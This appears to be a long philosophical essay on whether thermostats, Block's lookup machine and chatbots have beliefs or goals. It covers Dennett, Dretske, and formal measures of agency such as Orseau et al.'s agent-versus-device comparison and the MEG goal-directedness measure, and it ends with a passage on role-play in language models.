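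If you asked Ben at breakfast whether the bridge was closed, he would say without hesitation that it was, so he doesn't seem to be only half confident of it. Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to have a whole cluster of tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways, and that Ben has some of them but not others. Since people can have different parts of the cluster, a single number often can't describe how far they believe something. He argues that other theories of belief, including interpretationism, also have to allow for in-between cases, because a person's behaviour may fit the pattern of a belief only partly.

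We can extend this account to the thermostat, although Schwitzgebel's own examples are people. Someone who believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer might turn up the heating, shut a window, put on a jumper, complain, or worry about the pipes. The thermostat only turns on the heating, so it lacks far more of the tendencies that go with this belief and desire than Ben lacks of those that go with his belief.

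A defender of the thermostat could reply that it would shut the window if it had arms. Schwitzgebel allows some excuses of this kind. A man may believe that the ice is thin and not warn the other skaters, because he hasn't seen them or would enjoy watching them fall in. But Schwitzgebel insists there must be limits, since with enough excuses we could ascribe any tendency to anything. Besides arms, the thermostat would need some way to find out that the window was open and that shutting it would help. If we excuse it for lacking all of that, we could say just as truly that a stone would shut the window.

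## A remote-controlled body and a giant lookup table

A thermostat does so little of what a person who wanted a warm room would do that anyone who says it wants one has to explain why it doesn't do the rest. Philosophers have also imagined systems that do everything a person would do, and have argued that even these want nothing. If they are right, being able to predict a thing's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it is never enough to make it true that it has them.

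One such system comes from Christopher Peacocke, who also asked about the creature with only one way to catch flies. In 1983 he described a human body that has no brain and is controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer holds a vast but finite list of statements about what a typical human would do, given a certain history and stimulus, so the body behaves just as a person would. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, quotes Peacocke's verdict that the body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

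The other system is a machine that converses by teletype. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block supposed that programmers had listed every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one party's remarks all make sense. If you type sentence A, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When you reply with C, it finds the ones that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. In a tidier version, they store the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply for each thing you might type at each point.

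Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he meant having any thought or reason at all, not being clever. He also argued that an intelligent being could have sense organs that distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time. Programmers could then, in principle, use the same method to make a robot that behaved like a person in every situation. Peacocke's computer is such a device, and it controls a body from a distance.

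### Four steps against Dennett

We can turn these examples into an argument:

1. Anything whose behaviour is reliably and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires.
2. The marionette and the lookup machine are predictable in this way.
3. Neither of them has beliefs or desires.
4. So the first premise is false.

The first premise is Dennett's definition from *True Believers*. The second seems true by construction, since anyone who could predict Aunt Bertha from what she believes and wants could predict the machine equally well. Describing the machine this way would make it enormously easier to predict, because the alternative description is the list itself. A robot of this kind might even pass Bennett's test, because no single link between one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement covers everything it does. The programmers also chose all its entries to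 suit one personality, so their combination is no coincidence.

Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, rejects the third premise. She defends a version of interpretationism on which both systems count as thinkers, and argues that we can discredit our intuitions that they don't think. Block admits that intuitions about similar cases are easy to manipulate. The philosopher William Lycan had pointed out that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's sensory cortex, you might find it absurd that the molecules bouncing around you had anything to do with experience.

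The distance to Mars also makes Peacocke's example more persuasive than it should be. It is natural to imagine Martians at the controls, in which case the beliefs and desires behind the body's behaviour would be theirs. Byrne points out that the example needs neither the Martians nor the distance. He thinks that shrinking the computer and putting it in the body's skull shouldn't change our opinion of the body's mental life, and he finds Peacocke's verdict debatable.

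If Martians really are at the controls, Peacocke's verdict is much easier to accept. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. You could predict Jones's moves very well by supposing that he understands chess deeply and wants to win, but this works only because that is true of the grandmasters. Dennett could reply that the intentional system here is the whole arrangement, grandmasters included. That seems right, but it means that predicting what a thing does by ascribing beliefs and desires isn't enough to show that they belong to that thing. You also have to find out where its behaviour comes from. Such cases could really occur, since people can build remote-controlled bodies and Jones's trick needs only two chessboards.

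### The size of the table

In his main reply to the lookup machine, Dennett disputes the second premise. He thinks nothing like the machine could exist, because of *combinatorial explosion*, the way the number of possible combinations multiplies as a task gets longer.

We can see how serious this is by working out the size of the tree for a short conversation in Basic English, a simplified version of the language with 850 words. There are 850¹⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁹, ways to string ten of these words together. Hardly any of them make sense, so suppose that on average only ten of the 850 words could sensibly come next at each point. You could then type 10¹⁰ different ten-word remarks. The machine needs a reply to each of them, then a reply to each of the 10¹⁰ things you might say next, and so on:

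| Exchanges | Replies in the tree | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | Slightly more than the number of people alive |
| 2 | 10²⁰ | About twelve billion for each person alive |
| 5 | 10⁵⁰ | About the number of atoms in the Earth |
| 8 | 10⁸⁰ | About the number of atoms in the observable universe |

Eight exchanges of this length take about four minutes at an ordinary typing speed. With eleven sensible choices for each word instead of ten, the last tree would be about 2,000 times larger, because 1.1⁸⁰ is about 2,000.

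Block gave a much larger figure for an hour of conversation. He guessed that English has 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that the conversation would use about 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. The tree needs branches only for what the human might say, but if the human says half of the sentences, it still needs 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. Language models can talk for hours and fit on existing computers, so they can't be tables of this kind.

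Block suggested some ways to save space. Real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that did only as well as most people might manage with a few small trees and some tricks. He had in mind tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you told it that your father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. But Block agreed that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

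### Whether impossible machines matter

Block's main answer was that his machine only needs to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, one conceivable thing that has this capacity without being intelligent refutes the definition, even if the laws of physics rule out such a thing.

Dennett rejected the terms of these thought experiments. In *Get Real*, he asked whether something atom-for-atom identical to a shark, but with a cow for a mother, would be a shark. He thought a biologist would take the question for a laboured joke. Magnets attract iron and have a certain internal alignment. If physicists found something that attracted iron without the alignment, they would worry much less about what to call it than about their theory, which depends on the two going together. Dennett said that if he found an apparent believer with nothing suitable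 inside, his theory of mind would likewise be "sunk", and he wouldn't much care about the label.

This is a good answer if Dennett is only telling us how to recognise believers in the actual world. The lookup machine is then no more of a problem for him than the cow's shark is for biology. But *True Believers* says that being predictable in the right way is *all there is* to being a believer. That sounds like an account of what belief is, and it is fair to test such an account on imaginary cases.

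Block sharpens the difficulty in a footnote. Suppose that intelligence and sensible replies always go together in our world because only things with a certain cognitive structure can keep producing sensible replies. Block thinks we should then identify intelligence with the structure, not the replies. The magnet example doesn't help Dennett much here, since physicists explain why a magnet attracts iron by what is inside it.

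### Causing behaviour through meaning

The philosopher Fred Dretske also wanted more than prediction. He held that beliefs must cause behaviour *through* what they mean. When a soprano shatters a glass with a high note, the words she sings may have a meaning, but the glass would still have broken if they had meant something else. If I get an umbrella because I believe it is raining, what my belief means is supposed to be part of why I get it.

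It is hard to see how a state's meaning could affect behavior, because neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals, not to meanings. Dretske answered by looking at how animals learn. Suppose a rat has an internal state that occurs when a certain tone sounds, and pressing a lever after the tone brings food. With practice, this state comes to cause lever-pressing *because* it indicates the tone. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why it now makes the rat press the lever.

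The lookup machine has no such history. It matches your letters with stored letters and prints the ones that follow. The meaning of your question mattered to the programmers who wrote the entry, but it has no further part in producing the reply.

Dennett has a much less demanding view of causes. In *Real Patterns*, he says that anyone who finds a pattern that predicts behaviour has found a causal power, meaning a difference in the world that makes a later difference. We can test for it in the usual way, by changing one thing and seeing what happens. By that test, what the "Free Lunch" sign means to passers-by is a cause of the crowd. He thinks philosophers who deny that meaning is a cause in this case have taken their idea of causation from a few examples in physics and chemistry. In *Get Real*, he applies the same idea to the two black boxes joined by a wire, and calls the link between true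 sentences and the red light a causal generalisation, although every step in the wiring is purely physical.

This shows that meanings can be causes in one useful sense. But the sign draws a crowd only because people understand it and want lunch, so the example takes for granted the beliefs and desires that Dretske wanted to explain. The lookup machine also passes Dennett's test. If you change the meaning of your question, the reply changes to suit, and if you only reword the question, the reply still fits. Dretske's requirement, unlike Dennett's, separates the machine from a person who has learned to talk.

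### What prediction requires of the inside

In *True Believers*, Dennett says that his apparently shallow definition of a believer puts a "severe constraint" on what can be inside one. Because of combinatorial explosion, a brain can't store an answer for each case, so it must have some efficient way of producing answers as they are needed. Dennett also held that a brain full of sawdust or jelly couldn't sustain beliefs, because a brain needs parts that can change state when beliefs change.

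Unlike Fodor's theory, none of this requires sentences in the head. Dennett imagines that Tweedledum recognises faces by checking off a list of features, while Tweedledee's brain assesses the whole face at once. If the two methods gave the same results under all conditions, he would treat the difference as physiological and ascribe the same beliefs to both. Inner sentences wouldn't be enough for belief, either. If we found "belief-boxes" in people's heads and nearly identical ones in the trunks of redwood trees, where they did nothing, we would wonder why the trees had them, but we wouldn't conclude that the trees had beliefs.

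### A clause about inner causes

Dennett once accepted an amendment when he responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly *in a way that avoids combinatorial explosion*. Block replied that this concedes the main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He also thought the definition was still too broad. A computer could imitate you by calculating the path of every particle in your body, as Nozick's Martians do. The amount of computation wouldn't explode as the conversation went on, since the computer would keep solving the same equations. Block suspected it wouldn't be thinking, but admitted he hadn't fully argued for this.

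A clause that banned stored answers would exclude too much. Dennett points out that a sailor who finds his position in a book of tables is being sensible, not mindless. If Oscar Wilde had prepared witty replies in advance, they would still have been his. Dennett concludes that an intelligent agent could be at work behind a lookup table, though we might not be able to tell who it was. The obvious candidates for Block's machine are its programmers, and Block agrees that the wit is theirs.

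The philosopher Curry strengthens interpretationism in a different way. For him, the pattern that makes someone a believer includes how they are disposed to think and feel, as well as how they are disposed to act. This would exclude the marionette if it has no thoughts or feelings, but whether it has thoughts is what we were trying to find out.

A modest clause would require the system itself to produce its behaviour by combining and updating states that carry information about its situation. Wilde meets it, because he composed his replies and has to judge when to use them. Jones meets it too, but he combines only information about whose turn it is and which move to copy, so we can't credit him with the grandmasters' plans. The lookup machine uses what you tell it only to keep track of its place in the tree. Like Block's own view, the clause allows Martians to think by methods very different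 from ours. It doesn't settle whether the particle-calculating computer has beliefs, because that computer updates an enormous amount of information, but none of it is about your opinions.

Dennett does not need this clause to predict things that exist, apart from puppets and people like Jones, because nothing else that behaves like a person could rely on stored answers alone. He needs it, or something like it, if he wants to say what it is to have a belief and also accepts that the lookup machine has none.

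The thermostat easily meets Dennett's 1978 amendment, since it has too few states for a combinatorial explosion. On Dretske's account it comes closer to having a belief than the lookup machine does. Its metal strip controls the furnace because the strip's bend indicates the temperature, but an engineer made use of that fact, not the thermostat. The thermostat has more trouble meeting the modest clause, because it only compares one reading with one setting and never uses one of its three "beliefs" to work out or correct another. It is in effect a lookup table with three rows, so anyone who denies that Block's machine wants anything, on the grounds that it only looks up what to do, should say the same of the thermostat.

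## A dot moving on a grid: measuring how well a goal predicts

We can describe the same system as a *device*, using a rule that turns inputs into outputs (such as a lookup table), or as an *agent*, using a goal it is trying to achieve. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how to calculate which description fits the system's behaviour better. This is a version of Dennett's test in which both descriptions have to assign a probability to everything the system does.

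Suppose a dot moves one square at a time on a grid. It makes ten moves, all to the right, and we suspect that it wants to reach the right-hand edge. To allow for mistakes, our goal model gives a probability of 0.91 to the move that leads most directly to the edge and 0.03 to each of the other three. A random guess gives every move 0.25. The probability of all ten moves is therefore (0.91/0.25)¹⁰, or about 400,000, times higher under the goal model than under random guessing.

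The figure of 400,000 shows only that the dot isn't moving at random. The rule "always step right", with the same allowance for mistakes, also gives every move a probability of 0.91, so it predicts the moves exactly as well as the goal does.

Now suppose there is a wall immediately to the right of the dot's starting square, with the nearest gap three squares up. The dot moves up three times, then continues right. The goal model assigns each upward move a probability of 0.91, because going up is the quickest way to the edge, while "always step right" assigns each one 0.03. Over the three upward moves, the goal model leads by (0.91/0.03)³, or about 28,000 to 1.

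A defender of the rule can add a clause, "step up if there is a wall on your right", so that the rule again predicts as well as the goal does. If we then move the gap below the dot and the dot goes down, the rule needs another clause but the goal stays the same. Bennett's rabbit hunter is a much richer example of this.

We have to combine these ratios with how plausible we found each description beforehand. If we had thought the goal 100,000 times less likely than the simple rule, we would still favour the rule after the detour, by nearly 4 to 1. A common way to set such starting odds is to halve a description's weight for every extra bit it takes to write down. Since 28,000 is a little less than 2¹⁵, adding the clause about the wall to the rule is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 15 bits. The amended rule and the goal then fit the moves equally well, so we favour the shorter one. Which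 is shorter may depend on the language we write them in.

### Balloons and lookup tables

Orseau and colleagues compared whole families of descriptions instead of one goal and one rule. They gave the two families equal odds at the start, which makes the formula very simple:

P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed moves averaged over all the goals considered, and M_d is the same probability averaged over all the devices. Both averages give more weight to descriptions that seemed more plausible beforehand.

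In their experiments, a yellow triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There are four possible goals, one for each balloon, and an agent may make mistakes with any frequency. A device chooses its move based only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are six things it can face and four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations. With four moves to choose from in each, there are 4²⁴, or nearly 300 trillion, possible lookup tables.

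The experimenters steered the triangle along six paths. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better, and a one-point difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, by over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device, by at least 30 million to 1 |
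| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for magenta, then changes to green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, by about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

(The published figures for the wall-follower don't quite agree with one another, but the device wins easily on any of them.)

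The clumsy trip to the blue balloon gives much higher odds that the triangle is an agent than the direct trip to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. So the odds measure the evidence that the triangle has a goal, not how efficiently it pursues the goal or how much it wants to get there.

The other results depend heavily on which goals were on the list. One might say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but the list contained only balloons, so this goal was never tested. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because the experimenters allowed an agent to switch goals on the way. Without that allowance, the agent score is 92.1 instead of 30.3, and the odds favor a device by about a trillion to 1, though the triangle made exactly the same moves.

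Neither family fits the random path well. Giving every move a probability of 0.25 would score 138.6, which is better than both. The calculation divides all the probability between agents and devices, so the 92% it gives to devices means only that the device described the path less badly than the agent did.

Orseau and colleagues did no calculation for a thermostat, but they put it on the "knife edge" between mechanical and intentional descriptions, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They saw a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward part of the Go program AlphaGo, even though that part only reacts to the current position. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

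### Every program as a rival

The 300 trillion lookup tables are still a narrow set of alternatives, since none can store information from before the last move. Orseau and colleagues therefore also considered counting every possible computer program as a device, with the usual halving of weight for each extra bit of program length.

Some of those programs, however, contain a planner that works out how to reach a goal. A device program can therefore imitate any agent by including the planner, which adds a fixed amount to its length. However long we watch, the goal's advantage can never exceed what that extra length allows. One remedy is to penalize programs for their running time as well as their length. But this unfairly favors the agent explanation, because its planning time isn't counted, and everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggested compensating by counting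 the length of each goal twice. That is sensible, but we can't determine from the triangle's behavior whether twice is the right amount.

They also suggested that the starting odds could reflect the observer's own knowledge and computing power. Dennett's Martians, who can calculate anything easily, would then get different results from ours. The resulting probability depends on both the system and the observer, which is why the paper's subtitle describes its definition of agency as relative.

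Allowing every possible goal causes a different problem. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that for any system whose inputs fully determine its outputs, some goal and imagined environment make its behaviour the only optimal one. You can always suppose the system believes that a single departure from its actual behaviour would ruin its chances for ever. The triangle that runs in circles is then a perfect agent in a world where only circling leads to success. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a challenge to anyone, including Orseau and colleagues, who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They doubt that such a belief would often be a useful explanation, but admit that their theory has no way to rank it below a better one.

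Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by allowing only four goals and assuming that the agent knows the grid. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine the system's internal states instead of comparing predictions. They check whether these states could consistently serve as beliefs about hidden facts, with the system always acting as well as those beliefs allow.

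### If the heater cooled the room

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system actually did. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by what it does, the rock is perfect at stopping the water, but it would have stayed the same size if the pipe had been wider. They also point out that if a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour already has a very short description, and no goal can make it much shorter.

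They define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. Unlike the rock, a firm meets this definition if it would charge a different price after learning that its customers had become more careful with money.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Choosing left now gives it the 70% chance. If the mouse switches to left after enough trials to learn about the new ice, its choice depends on the effects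 of choosing left or right.

A second experiment can separate what the mouse wants from how it gets it. If we make cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned such experiments into an algorithm and proved that, under certain assumptions, it correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals. One assumption is that agents always respond optimally to changes they know about, but real animals and people don't always do so.

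The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler and the room is at 18.8°C, the thermostat turns the cooler on and keeps it on because the room gets colder. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but that an existing thermostat on its own isn't. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different world, but a finished policy generally wouldn't change.

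This is a useful way to locate a goal, but including the creators makes the test very easy to pass. If lecturers had always sat on the floor, a joiner would have made Dennett's lectern shorter, so the lectern and joiner together also count as an agent, even though only the joiner adapts. Bennett's account similarly implies that people, not mousetraps, want to catch mice. It seems better to attribute the goal to the designer alone than partly to the thermostat.

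The meaning of "adapting" is also less clear than it looks. A thermostat sends different messages at 18.8°C and 21.2°C, but it follows the same rule both times, and Kenton and colleagues require the rule to change. If a thermostat had a chip that detected when running the machine made the room colder, and then reversed the thermostat's messages, the thermostat would seem to have changed its rule. But an engineer could say it had followed one longer rule all along, with the machine's recent effects as an extra input.

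Kenton and colleagues distinguish agents from other systems by dividing the variables in a model into two kinds. Ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, take a value on each trial. *Mechanism* variables, such as how slippery the ice is, determine how the ordinary ones affect each other. An agent's rule responds to changes in the mechanism variables. The modeller has to decide which variables are which, and that decision can affect whether a system counts as an agent.

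The choice of variables can also make a means look like a goal. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model leaves out what an agent cares about, the algorithm will label whatever directly affects the missing variable as the goal. If a model of the thermostat's designers includes the room's temperature but not anybody's comfort, they will appear to want a room at 20°C for its own sake. Adding comfort to the model would show that they want the temperature as a means to comfort.

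*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling et al., 2025) bases its definition of agency on this one and requires a system to be able to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. McCarthy's thermostat has no such representation, since he gave it no belief that its messages would warm the room.

### Bits per decision

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. Two of them, MacDermott and Everitt, later helped to develop a measure that comes in degrees and, like Dennett's test, depends on prediction. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

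MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

The parts of the formula are as follows:

- π is the system's actual policy, and U is the goal we are testing, written as a *utility function* that gives a number to each outcome.
- D is a decision, and Pa_D is whatever information the system has when it makes that decision.
- |dom(D)| is the number of options, so log(1/|dom(D)|) is the score of a random guess.
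- Π_U is the set of policies we would expect from something with goal U, at every level of skill. For each average level of success that is possible, it contains the most random policy that achieves it.
- "max" means that we use whichever of these policies, π′, best predicts the system.
- Σ_D adds up the results for all the decisions, and E_π averages over the situations that the system actually gets into.

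Using the most random policy at each level of success avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves it. For a single decision, these policies choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes more likely.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting goal model also assigns this a probability of 80%. Its average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.72 using base-2 logarithms. A random guess between two options scores −1. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 1 bit.

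An on/off heater control can be scored the same way. Suppose it decides once a minute whether to run the heater, the room is always clearly too cold or too warm, and the right choice is equally valuable in both cases. If the control always chooses correctly, the best goal model gives each choice it makes a probability of 1, so the control scores log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit per decision, the maximum for a choice between two options. A faulty control that chooses correctly 90% of the time scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and one that chooses correctly half the time, whatever the temperature, scores zero.

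A control that always chose wrongly would also score 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score, but they chose the simpler version. If someone cuts the wires to the heater, the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues proved that, under MEG, nothing can be goal-directed towards an outcome it can't affect. McCarthy wanted to say that this thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold, but under MEG it would have no goal of warming the room.

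The thermostat gets full marks here because MEG compares the goal with random guessing. Its switching rule would get full marks too. The three methods therefore treat an ordinary thermostat very differently:

| Method | What the goal has to beat | Result for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Input-output rules | About even |
| Kenton and colleagues | No rival; the system must adapt when its actions have different effects | Not an agent without its designer |
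| MacDermott and colleagues | Random choice | The highest possible score, 1 bit per decision |

MEG also grows with the number of decisions and options. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, a perfectly predictable game of 40 moves scores at most 40 × log₂ 30, or about 196 bits. The heater control makes 1,440 decisions a day and could score 1,440 bits. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random. On that interpretation, a day of heater decisions could provide about seven times as much evidence of goal-directedness as the chess game, but this doesn't mean the heater control wants a warm room seven times as much as the chess player wants to win.

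One of their theorems is that a system which can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer one. Their example is that an agent with a goal for next week must also appear to have one for tomorrow. A thermostat affects the room only through the heater, so it scores at least as high for having the heater run when the room has been cold as for keeping the room warm. MEG therefore can't show that the thermostat wants the room to be warm and not merely the heater to run when the room has been cold.

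### Wind and a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a grid of four rows and ten columns called CliffWorld. The player starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. Most of the top row between these corners is a cliff, and 30% of the time the wind pushes the player an extra square up. The player gains 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

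The first experiment used policies that made random moves with increasing frequency. For each one, the experimenters measured MEG for the game's real reward, then searched for the reward that gave the highest MEG, using a small neural network to represent possible rewards. When a tenth of the moves were random, the two scores were 2.4 and 26.1. At a half they were 0.20 and 2.9, and at seven tenths both were close to zero. (These are totals in natural logarithms, and one unit is about 1.44 bits.)

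In the second experiment, the policies were always optimal but the goal got easier, because the experimenters extended it along the top row and down the last column:

| Length of goal region | MEG for the real reward | Highest MEG found for any reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that when a goal is easy, many policies do well at it, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the real reward falls accordingly, apart from a small rise at the end. The other score stays high because the player always heads for the nearest part of the goal region, so it looks as if it wants only those few squares, which is a harder goal to achieve by accident. The player therefore gets a higher score for this narrower goal than for the one it was given, which was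 the whole region.

A perfect search could not have produced the top row of the table, because the real reward is one of the rewards it could have found. The search guarantees only a lower limit, and a network with a different random start may do better or worse.

A perfect player scores 37.8 for the real reward, but one that moves at random a tenth of the time scores only 2.4. A likely reason is that the goal model makes mistakes less likely the more reward they lose, whereas a random move is as likely to take the player over the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' agents make all mistakes equally often, so their model would probably have fitted these players better. The score therefore depends on what kind of mistakes we expect as well as on the goal.

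### Criticism and repairs

MacDermott and colleagues list several limits of their measure. If any utility function over a policy's own actions is allowed, a policy that involves no chance always counts as perfectly goal-directed towards those actions. This is the lectern trick again, so they consider only goals about other things, such as where the player ends up. If they leave out the variable that a system's goal concerns, its score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of the grid.

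Computing MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, so observation alone isn't enough. Even experimenters who can design the environments must make strong assumptions to identify a goal from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists these assumptions, which include that the agent sees everything relevant and adjusts perfectly to every new environment.

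MacDermott and colleagues also object that *Discovering Agents*, which two of them helped write, never defines what makes something a mechanism variable. They can describe essentially the same mouse with or without such variables, and the earlier algorithm finds an agent only in the description that includes them. MEG gives both descriptions the same score. But they concede that watching how a system responds to changes, as Kenton and colleagues do, may be the better way to separate its true goals from ones that merely happen to fit its behaviour so far.

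Rajcic and Søgaard, who think that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, tested MEG on hypothetical mice. One looks for cheese in a grid that has none, so wandering about is as good as any other plan. They concede that MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, but object that every behaviour then gets the same score. That seems right, since no behaviour in an empty grid is evidence of wanting cheese. Another mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They think its score depends on how we set up the model. But if the utility depends only on ending up in the hole, every policy achieves the same utility, so Π_U contains only the random policy and the score is again zero.

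Their example with two mice shows a more serious problem. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may have expected this. The formula for MEG treats the world outside the system as fixed, but here that world includes another mouse that reacts. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

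Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can do better by looking inside. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's raw numbers which task it had learned, but the program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in too many ways for the goal to have a recognisable pattern. This is weak evidence, because reading raw numbers is about the crudest way to examine a network. Anyone could probably have identified the tasks by giving each network a few examples and seeing which it got right.

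MEG also can't reliably distinguish a clumsy system that does its best from a skilled one that hardly tries. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) address this by comparing a system's performance with the best it could have done given its abilities, so a system that performs poorly can still get the highest score.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no repair will remove the observer's choices. They take agency to require four things: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate inside the boundary, a goal, and outputs that adapt to inputs in pursuit of it. They argue that each depends on a prior choice, and call the four choices a *reference frame*. For instance, we can draw the boundary around a thermostat in several places. Even a broken thermostat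 that always sets the room to 20°C has a goal if we define goals loosely enough. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness might provide a principle for making them. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of a perspective and not of the system. It proposes sorting systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, and reserving agency for the highest class.

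The objection is hasty. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two passengers who disagree about it can each work out what the other will measure. We can convert scores in the same way when only the rival description changes. For example, the thermostat's goal and its switching rule each beat random guessing by 1 bit per decision, so the goal predicts no better than the rule. Nobody has a similar way to convert a score when someone redraws the boundary to include the designer, or adds to the list a goal that no one had thought of.

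## A chatbot asked what it prefers

If you ask a chatbot whether it would rather write a poem or tidy a spreadsheet, it may say it would prefer the poem. We would usually accept that answer from a person, but with a chatbot we first have to decide what the preference would belong to.

A chatbot contains a *language model*, a neural network trained to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Given a text w₁ ... wₙ, the network produces a probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ ... wₙ) for each token that could come next. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If "poem" has a probability of 0.8 and "spreadsheet" 0.2, the program will pick "spreadsheet" about one time in five, even though the network hasn't changed.

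*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how developers turn the network into a chatbot. Developers put a hidden script before the user's first message that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the network continues it with the sort of thing that assistant would say. They usually also adjust the network using ratings of its answers, a stage called *post-training*.

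We could therefore ascribe the preference to the network, to this one conversation, or to the character who speaks in it.

### Role-play and twenty questions

On Shanahan and colleagues' account, the chatbot plays a character who has preferences, but the network behind it has none. Users who provoke a chatbot into making threats haven't uncovered its true nature, because the same network can play friendly and nasty characters, none of which is its real character.

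The network also doesn't settle on one character at the start. Suppose you ask a chatbot to think of an object and then try to guess it in twenty questions. When you give up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If you regenerate that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so the object can't have been fixed from the start. A preference for poems might likewise be one of several that fit the conversation so far.

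This argument is weaker for current chatbots than it was in 2023. Shanahan and colleagues mainly described networks before post-training, which gives a chatbot a much more definite default character. They also pointed out that a chatbot could record its object in hidden notes, and many chatbots now reason in such notes before they answer.

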